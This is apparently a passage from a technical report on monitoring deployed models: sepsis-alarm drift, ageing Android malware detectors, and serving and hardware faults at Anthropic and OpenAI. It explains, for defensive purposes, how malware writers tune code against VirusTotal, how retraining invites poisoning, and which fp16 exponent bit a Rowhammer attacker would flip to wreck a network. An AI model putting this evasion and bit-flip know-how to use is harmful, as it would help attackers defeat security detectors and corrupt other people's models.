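The smallest difference the test flags is 19 percentage points for 100 measurements, 1.9 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. A hospital with 1,000 patients produces 96,000 sepsis scores a day, so a comparison of two days would flag differences too small to matter. It would also flag differences more often than the 5 per cent level implies, because the test assumes independent measurements and the 96 daily scores of one patient resemble each other.

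An operator can avoid this oversensitivity by taking one score per patient and checking whether the gap is larger than the usual variation between weeks. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert ranged from 8.5 to 9.6 per cent. It rose to 10.6 per cent in the second week, while the number of alerts was still normal because the wards were emptying. Tracking the share would have given a warning about a week earlier than tracking the count. A single hospital's figures vary more than the combined figures for 24 hospitals, so its warning might have come later.

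### Drift that inputs cannot reveal

A hypothetical alarm goes off for every patient with a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a fever, and 80 of these have sepsis, as do 20 of the other 800. Later, 200 in 1,000 still have a fever, but only 20 of these have sepsis, as do 80 of the other 800. Precision has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, and recall from 80 to 20 per cent. The population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are both zero, because the share of patients with a fever hasn't changed.

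Only labels, or a substitute such as a nurse's judgement, can reveal pure concept drift. The inputs have the same distribution before and after the drift, so any statistic calculated from them alone does too, including the model's scores.

Real changes rarely affect only the inputs or only their meaning. COVID-19 altered both, so drift statistics would probably have shown that something was wrong in March 2020, but they could not have shown whether the alerts were still right. Drift statistics can also flag harmless changes, such as a hospital opening a ward for older patients whose risks the model estimates correctly.

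### Late labels and altered labels

An operator who has labels can calculate precision and recall directly, but the labels may arrive late. If a model predicts death within 30 days and staff check it once a month, a fault that begins just after a check may not appear in complete data for about two months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking an earlier outcome, such as survival after five days. This can mislead if a new treatment only postpones deaths from the first week to the third.

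Sepsis labels also depend on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits using three established definitions. The definition intended for research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, the one for quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and 0.94, and the one for public-health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and 0.85. A hospital that changes its definition may think that the model has improved or deteriorated when only the labels have changed.

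Labels are hardest to use when the alarm itself has altered them. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them. Only ten flagged patients deteriorate, so the alarm's precision appears to be 10 per cent when it is 40, and an operator might retire a model that works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. Apparent precision was then off by about 65 per cent of its true value, although the model had not changed.

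Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changes the overall rate of bad outcomes:

true precision = observed precision − (model's effect on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowers the rate by 3 percentage points and flags 10 per cent of patients, so true precision is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40 per cent. The effect is hard to determine because doing so requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas the sepsis model makes 96 a day. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give cleaner labels but may put those patients at risk.

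Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because the research definition counts a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore cause the patient to be labeled septic, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched to the new version.

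Running a model silently, without showing staff its scores, avoids both distortions. Dutta and colleagues did this for almost six months in 2024, calculated the AUROC every week and found no drift. Changes add up over longer periods, however. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis case and wrongly flagged seven more patients without sepsis than it had in 2008–2010.

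### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted features, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. The results of three evaluations from 2026 are mostly consistent. The Tufts figures come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the version without local adjustment.

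| Study | Version | AUROC per hospital visit | Precision at about 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, same patients | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Second | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | Second | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better, but between 74 and 87 per cent of its alarms are still false. Results per visit also overstate its performance, because they use each patient's highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and precision to 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

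The studies differ on how to handle the excess alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. Silencing saves staff time, but a hospital should count the cases it hides before relying on it.

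All of these data are from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how the second version would perform during a shock like the one in 2020.

### Recalibrating, restricting and switching off

The right response depends on what has changed. If only the prevalence of sepsis has changed, the operator can recalibrate the model by converting its scores into new risk estimates. When prevalence falls from 10 to 2 per cent, the overall odds of sepsis fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49, so each patient's odds shrink by a factor of about 5.4. An estimated risk of 30 per cent becomes about 7 per cent. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot repair a model whose features have changed their meaning. Such a model needs retraining, but in the first weeks of a new disease there are hardly any labelled cases to retrain it on.

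Changing the threshold is faster. In April 2020 a hospital could have raised it until nurses could handle the number of alerts. This works if the sickest patients still get the highest scores. If fever no longer helps identify sepsis, a higher threshold reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. Hospitals also need different thresholds. To reach 60 per cent recall with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37.

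An operator can also restrict the alarm to the patients for whom it still works. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for scores from the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital might keep the alarm only in the emergency department. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that applies such a restriction itself, marking unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. Every restriction leaves some ill patients without an alarm. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that period.

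Switching the alarm off removes its protection for every patient, much as failing open does for every user of a bot detector. The 2021 study allows a rough estimate of what is lost and how much nursing time is saved. Over ten and a half months, the alarm flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 17 a month. For each of them, it flagged 38 patients in total. If checking a flagged patient takes ten minutes, that is more than six hours of nursing time for one chance of earlier treatment. This may well be worthwhile in a normal year. But in April 2020 there were more alerts and nurses were short of time, so the hospital had good reason to switch the alarm off, even without proof that the alerts had become less accurate.

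Such a decision requires weighing nurses' time against missed cases, so it should not be left to a drift statistic. The vendor cannot make it either, since Epic says that each health system must balance missed cases against false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee of people who understand both the model and its use on the wards, and an easy way for clinicians to report problems and learn the outcome. Michigan had both, and within weeks the nurses' complaints reached people with the authority to act.

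Many organisations are less well prepared. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 publications and found that tools mostly automate the detection of problems, while people still do much of the investigation and response. Only nine of the 78 publications that presented a method or tool had evaluated it in live use. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, also found that monitoring rarely connects to a person accountable for acting on it.

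A committee may also be too slow to respond to a problem overnight. A hospital can let a senior nurse or the doctor on duty pause the alerts immediately and have the committee review the pause within a few days. During the pause, it can keep the model running silently to collect labels that no alert has influenced, and resume the alerts once precision has returned to an agreed level. Michigan eventually resumed live alerts from the original model, which continued until the second version replaced it in November 2024.

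## How malware detectors age, and what retraining can do

Malware changes in response to the programs that detect it, unlike the virus that disturbed the sepsis alarm. According to *Trident* (2026), malware writers often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of antivirus products, and modify the code until no product flags it. The finished program is an evasion attack on current detectors. As it spreads, it also changes the mix of files that every detector receives, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from drift. Malware researchers usually call the whole process concept drift.

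Attackers are only part of the reason malware detectors age. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, compared Android apps from each year with those from 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, say that updates to harmless software usually have little effect on detection. Both can be right, since an app's features can change a lot without making it look malicious.

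Drift that attackers cause also calls for a different detector design. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that defenders focus too much on preventing evasion and too little on recovering from it. If a detector uses every informative feature, an attacker who evades it has learned to imitate harmless files in all of them. The operator then struggles to notice the attack or retrain against it. A detector that holds some features in reserve is easier to evade, but those features can still reveal the attack.

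### Testing in the right order

Published results once suggested that detecting Android malware was nearly a solved problem. They typically gave an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The spam filter with 97.8 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall has an F1 of about 0.94. Some malware papers reported 0.99.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that such scores were due in large part to how researchers had set up their tests. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 12,735 of them malicious. They counted an app as malware if at least four products on VirusTotal flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three. They then tested two well-known detectors. DREBIN is a linear model that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid analyses how an app's functions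 call one another. For the results in the table, the training and test data had the same share of malware.

| Split between training and test data | Share of malware | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Random splitting inflates a detector's test score because malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts some members of almost every family into the training data, even families that did not yet exist when an operator would have trained the detector. Training only on apps older than the test apps removes this advantage.

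The share of malware in the test set matters just as much. Estimates for Android at the time ranged from 6 to 18.8 per cent, so Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10. A program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.18 when 10 per cent of the test apps are malicious, but 0.95 when 90 per cent are. The two scores in the third row are therefore about as good as those from flagging every app.

A subtler mistake is to use harmless apps and malware from different years. A detector can then appear to recognise malware when it has learned to recognise an app's age, for instance from Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

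### Area under time

A single F1 for two years does not show how quickly a detector declines. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 for each month and summarise the curve as the area under time (AUT). For monthly scores f₁ to f_N,

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four consecutive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is 2.10/3, or 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, even though the first detector had fallen to 0.5 by the fourth month. An operator should therefore look at the monthly scores as well.

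Over 24 months, DREBIN had an area under time (AUT) of 0.58, and a neural network that used DREBIN's features had 0.64. MaMaDroid had only 0.32, although its published score was the best of the three. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might still prefer DREBIN.

The starting year also affects the result. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained DREBIN on each of four successive years of one dataset and tested it on the year after. AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 for DREBIN and from 0.42 to 0.83 for another detector, MalScan. The researchers call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and spread over several starting years.

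### Newer data, same decline

Later studies confirm that detectors age, sometimes within months. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a detector on one year of apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Kamol and colleagues collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first year only. The detectors that used static features, which can be read from an app's files without running it, scored about 90 per cent on apps from 2014, around 40 per cent on those from 2016–2017 and 28 to 36 per cent on later ones.

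No operator would leave a detector unchanged for twelve years, so the last figures are a worst case. The detectors kept an AUROC of 80 to 85 per cent on the later apps, so they still usually ranked malware above harmless apps. Moving the threshold may therefore recover some of the lost F1, though an operator would need labels for recent apps to find the right one.

The most careful recent test is less encouraging, because its detectors declined despite regular retraining. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran ten detectors on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and retrained them every month with 400 new labels. Every detector's F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. The best average F1 score was 43.5 per cent, from a system that *DRMD* (2025) introduced.

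When Herzog and colleagues ran some of the same methods on three older datasets, the best F1 scores at 400 labels a month were between 84.5 and 92.9 per cent, with little or no decline. A plausible explanation, from Chow and colleagues, who compiled the first version of the newer dataset, is that detectors can score well by recognising where an app came from. They trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores, and it scored 0.90 on similar data. When they swapped the stores in the test data, it scored 0.08. One of the older datasets has the same flaw, since nearly all its harmless apps come from Google Play and 82 per cent of its malware comes from a malware archive. It also counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus products flag it, which favours malware that is easy to recognise. The newer dataset requires only two, so it is probably closer to what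 a detector meets in practice, but it may also contain more mislabelled apps.

Detectors based on language models may age more slowly than conventional ones. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run an app and judge its behaviour without training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of a conventional detector trained on older apps fell from 92.5 to 61.5 per cent. However, the agents' recall fell to about 77 per cent on the 2021 apps, partly because some malware stays inactive until certain conditions are met. The test may also overstate the agents' accuracy, because if their language model is newer than the apps, its training text could include later reports about the same malware.

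### What a labelling budget buys

The obvious remedy is to retrain regularly, but someone has to label the new apps. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. They compared the cost and benefit of several strategies over two years:

| Strategy | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined (DREBIN / MaMaDroid) | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
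| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Reject uncertain apps | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label every app | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling every file at 80 a day would take 900 days, longer than the two years available. Labelling only the 1 per cent of files that DREBIN is least certain about takes nine days and gives it more than half of the improvement that labelling every file would. Choosing the most useful examples for experts to label is called active learning.

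One remedy in the same study needs no new labels. Raising the share of malware in DREBIN's training data from 10 to 25 per cent increased its AUT to 0.62. It also increased the number of false alarms from 965 to 2,156, so the remedy's value depends on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate.

Chen, Ding and Wagner improved how apps are chosen for labelling. Their system places similar apps close together and sends experts those that fit poorly with nearby labelled examples, as members of a new malware family would. With 200 labels a month over about six years, it missed 9 per cent of malware, compared with 14 per cent for the best earlier method and 38 per cent for a detector that never changed. False alarms also fell. With 400 labels a month, the same method reached an F1 of 70.5 per cent on Kamol and colleagues' apps from 2018 to 2025, about twice the score of detectors without updates.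 But an adapted version averaged only 39 per cent in Herzog and colleagues' test. An operator therefore can't assume that using the labelling budget from a published study will reproduce its results.

Labels also arrive late. Antivirus products' verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle, according to research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues. *ActDroid* (2024) shows that choices that look best when labels arrive instantly can be wrong when tested with a realistic delay. A detector that labels new apps itself avoids the wait, but its errors then become training data. Chen, Ding and Wagner describe one such system, DroidEvolver, which was quickly ruined by its own labeling errors.

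Operators can also save computing time by retraining only when the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with retraining at fixed intervals and with no retraining, in 400 experiments. The paper's new drift detector learns what most of the data look like and raises an alarm when the ratio of outliers to normal examples changes. Retraining after an alarm gave almost the same accuracy as retraining at fixed intervals, with far fewer retrainings. Each retraining still requires labels, and the drift detector, like the drift statistics in the hospital case, can miss a change that leaves the inputs' distribution intact. Attackers may look for such changes. A sensible schedule therefore combines an alarm with a maximum interval between retrainings, so that operators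 update the malware detector even without an alarm.

### Refusing to judge unfamiliar apps

An operator can also have the detector withhold its verdict on apps unlike known examples. Transcend and its successor Transcendent, introduced in *Transcending Transcend* (2020), compare each new app with known examples of the class the detector assigned it. If the detector labels an app harmless but only 2 of 100 known harmless apps are at least as unusual, the app's credibility is 0.02. An app whose credibility is below a threshold goes into quarantine until an expert examines it. *Transcending Transcend* used thresholds that rejected less than 15 per cent of apps.

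In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, rejection lowered MaMaDroid's AUT but raised DREBIN's from 0.58 to 0.72. With DREBIN, it put about 14 per cent of all apps in quarantine, whereas labelling 709 apps achieved almost the same AUT with a fourteenth of the expert work.

Herzog and colleagues set thresholds to reject about 400 apps a month, or 11.7 per cent of arrivals on average. Transcendent raised the F1 score on the remaining apps by 6 to 7 percentage points. However, nine of the 16 combinations of detector and confidence score did worse after rejection, because many of the rejected apps were malware that the detector had correctly identified. If experts review the rejected apps, this malware doesn't get through, but they spend time on apps the detector had already classified correctly. The workload was also hard to predict. One method rejected 23.6 per cent of apps, twice the intended share.

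Both rejection and active learning rely on the detector being uncertain when it is wrong. In the same test, no method's 400 least certain verdicts in a month contained more than 31 per cent of that month's errors. An operator should therefore use part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen apps, which can reveal errors the detector makes confidently. But a hundred random apps contain only about ten malicious ones, so estimating recall takes several months of samples.

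### Features that change slowly

A detector would need fewer labels if it used features that kept their meaning for years. Kamol and colleagues found that static features, such as permissions, changed least and that the structure of function calls changed most. This fits the poor result of MaMaDroid, which relies on function calls. Its developers had expected it to need less frequent retraining. Combining static features, call structure and observed behaviour helped somewhat, raising F1 on the latest apps from 36 to 48 per cent for one type of model.

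A feature may have stayed the same only because attackers did not need to change it to evade detectors, so its past stability is weak evidence that it will not change in future. Static features are also easy to disguise. *LAMDA* (2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, a malicious program that obscures its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions. In Herzog and colleagues' test, TIF, a detector designed to rely on stable features, averaged 38.3 per cent and lost 1.2 points a month, almost the same as an ordinary neural network.

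### What retraining can break

Retraining restores some accuracy and makes an attacker's knowledge of the old model less useful, as it did for the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) describes a system that adds randomness to its training so that each new version relies on different features. If an attacker has found web addresses that the current version misses, the next version may catch them.

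The same variation can undo earlier successes. Ghiani and colleagues updated detectors step by step, as antivirus companies often must, since about 450,000 new malicious files appear every day and retraining on all past data becomes impractical. After some updates, 3 to 6 per cent of the malware that the old version had caught got past the new one. They measure such losses with the negative flip rate:

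NFR = (examples the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all examples)

Suppose the old model detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files. The new model detects 60 files that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one detected. Those 40 files make the negative flip rate 4 per cent. Recall still rises from 90 to 92 per cent, so anyone who looks only at averages will approve the update. Chow and colleagues heard from industry partners that old malware still circulates years after it first appears, so the 40 missed files can do harm. Signatures catch exact copies of them, but often miss slightly altered ones.

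Ghiani and colleagues reduced these losses by up to half. During training, they penalized the new model for departing from the old model's output, most strongly on examples the old model got right. Detection remained competitive in most of their tests. Removing the losses entirely this way would also prevent the new model from learning anything that conflicts with the old one.

Retraining also exposes a detector to poisoning, in which files that attackers send out end up in the training data. A drift alarm does not necessarily protect against this. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for malware detectors work differently on drift detectors, so an operator has to test both detectors together.

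### Before a new model replaces the old one

The operator should first test the new model on files that are newer than any in its training data and include a realistic share of malware. If the training data run to the end of September, the operator can test on October's files. Because one month may be unusually easy, it helps to repeat the procedure with several earlier cut-off dates and compare the old and new models each time.

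The operator also needs a fixed collection of malware that earlier versions caught, weighted towards families still in circulation, and another of harmless programs that its staff depend on, because a model that blocks the payroll software is unusable whatever its F1 score. If the new model detects all of 300 files chosen at random from the malware the old one caught, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of that malware. The files should come from many families, since 300 near copies of one program provide little more evidence than a single file. The malware collection should also include files that attackers or testers have altered to evade earlier versions.

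The operator needs to check new training data separately, especially files from outsiders and labels that have changed since the last update. After retraining, the operator has to reset the alarm and quarantine thresholds, because the new model's scores may be on a different scale. The new model can then run alongside the old one without raising alarms or quarantining files, while experts examine a sample of the files on which the two disagree. If the losses are acceptable, the operator rolls out the new model in stages.

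Most organisations buy their malware detector and can't choose how the vendor retrains it. They can still keep the two collections of files, install each update on a few test machines first, and scan the files there automatically. The scan takes minutes, so it barely delays the update on the other machines.

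## Faults in serving software and hardware that corrupt a model's answers

The software and chips that run a model can introduce errors that make its answers worse, even when its weights and the questions it receives have not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how this happened to its Claude language models in August and September 2025. Three faults overlapped, and engineers took weeks to separate them.

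Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Customers can reach the models through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The same model can therefore run on several combinations of hardware and software, and Anthropic aims for the same quality from all of them.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

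Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic had configured some servers for a million-token window it was preparing for Claude Sonnet 4. From 5 August a routing fault sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, and the answers were worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

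About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even if each request had only a 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, independent of the others, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one bad answer. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. As a result, some users got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

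The misrouted share also varied by platform. It never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix between 4 and 18 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random according to these probabilities. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A setting meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

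An operator can detect this kind of fault without labels by counting characters from unexpected alphabets and checking whether generated code is valid. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### The most likely token goes missing

The third fault arose in the step that discards unlikely tokens before one is picked at random. The software keeps the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires ranking the tokens, which is slow when the model is spread over many chips. Anthropic used a faster, approximate ranking that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

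In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most probable token, and added a workaround. They later traced the loss to a mismatch between number formats. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, made the chip run some operations in 32 bits. In a simplified example, a token has a probability of 0.401, which bf16 stores as about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.401 and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the token is lost because its stored value is too low.

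On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate ranking, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors appeared only in certain model configurations and when the server processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools changed the result.

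Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and restored the model's earlier code on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after linking users' complaints to the fault. It also restored the earlier code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model. Anthropic has since switched to exact ranking, which is slightly less efficient.

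### Why tests and complaints did not isolate the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. None of this caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, an experiment published on the personal research page aaaab3n.moe, suggests how far such recovery can go. The model still scored 75 per cent after the researcher scrambled its stored record of the preceding text.

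The tests were also too noisy. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of test questions correctly on the right server and 50 per cent on the wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by almost one point. The tester would need about 35,000 questions for the drop to be twice the chance variation. If 16 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by 6.4 points and 90 questions would be enough, but only if the test questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests.

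Users' reports contained the missing information, but they were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic gave the fault's dates in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

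Underwood, who had warned that the public often discovers such incidents first, was head of reliability at Anthropic by 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Underwood's apology for "a rough summer". It also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. A test that compared approximate with exact rankings for many batch sizes might well have caught the third fault. The test could also have missed it, since the fault came and went depending on the operations around it, and would not have helped with the routing fault.

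Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also planned better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the team found several small problems rather than one large one. The team ran the same tests on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. It also found that a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Anthropic had seen almost the same symptom two months earlier, with a different cause.

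The Codex team made diagnosis easier by removing more than 60 feature flags, which switch optional behaviour on and off, so there were fewer combinations to examine. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

Overlapping faults are hard to diagnose in ordinary software too. OpenAI engineers spent weeks on crashes in a data service behind ChatGPT's search, and they found strong evidence against every explanation they tried. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026), they had mistaken two bugs for one. Bronson (2026), in *Core dump epidemiology*, says they solved the problem by studying the whole population of crashes instead of individual cases.

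In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again, although the models and Anthropic's programming interface (API) were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the models:

| Change | Purpose | Effect | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Faster answers | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March – 7 April |
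| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made its choices | 26 March – 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | Less wordy output | Worse code | 16 – 20 April |

The second change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The third passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions and has more of its staff use the same version as customers.

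### Chips that miscalculate without an error

Hardware can also corrupt answers through silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) summarises studies by Google and Meta. In 2021 Google engineers described "mercurial cores", which are processor cores with manufacturing defects that factory tests had missed. Such a core may be right 99.99 per cent of the time and fail only when running a particular instruction on particular numbers at a particular temperature. At Google, these cores corrupted encryption keys and damaged database indexes. Meta examined more than a million processors and found roughly one fault per thousand devices.

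At that rate, an operator with 20 processors has about a 2 per cent chance of owning a faulty one, and an operator with 5,000 should expect about five. These figures are for general-purpose processors, and the rate for GPUs may differ. A large model may need dozens of chips to produce one answer, so one faulty chip can affect every request that its group handles.

The developers of RocksDB, a widely used data storage library, recently encountered a possible hardware fault. One of their tests had run for four years without failing, then failed twice in two months. The two failures occurred in different data centres but on the same type of hardware (RocksDB, 2026). An engineer who saw only one failure could have dismissed it as a random error. RocksDB now uses a growing share of processor time for checks that would be unnecessary if processors always calculated correctly.

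### What one flipped bit can do

Memory can fail as well, by changing a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. How much this matters depends on which bit it is. The common 16-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f. For ordinary values, these bits stand for the number

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

In fp16, a weight of 0.5 has a sign bit of 0, a fraction field of 0 and an exponent field of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent field becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which hardly matters. In bf16, which has eight exponent bits, flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

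In a linear spam filter, a weight of 32,768 would overwhelm all the others whenever its feature was present, but the filter would behave normally on other messages. In a neural network, later layers build on the results of earlier ones, so one enormous value can spoil almost every answer. A random bit flip is much less likely to do this than one chosen by an attacker, because ten of the 16 bits belong to the fraction, and flipping one of those changes a weight by at most half. An attacker who can pick the bit would flip the first exponent bit, which is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so flipping it makes any such weight far larger in magnitude.

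### Deliberate bit flips and error-correcting memory

Intensive use of some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also works on a GPU, the Nvidia A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), that attack flipped 16 bits per gigabyte, which was enough to make machine-learning models less accurate.

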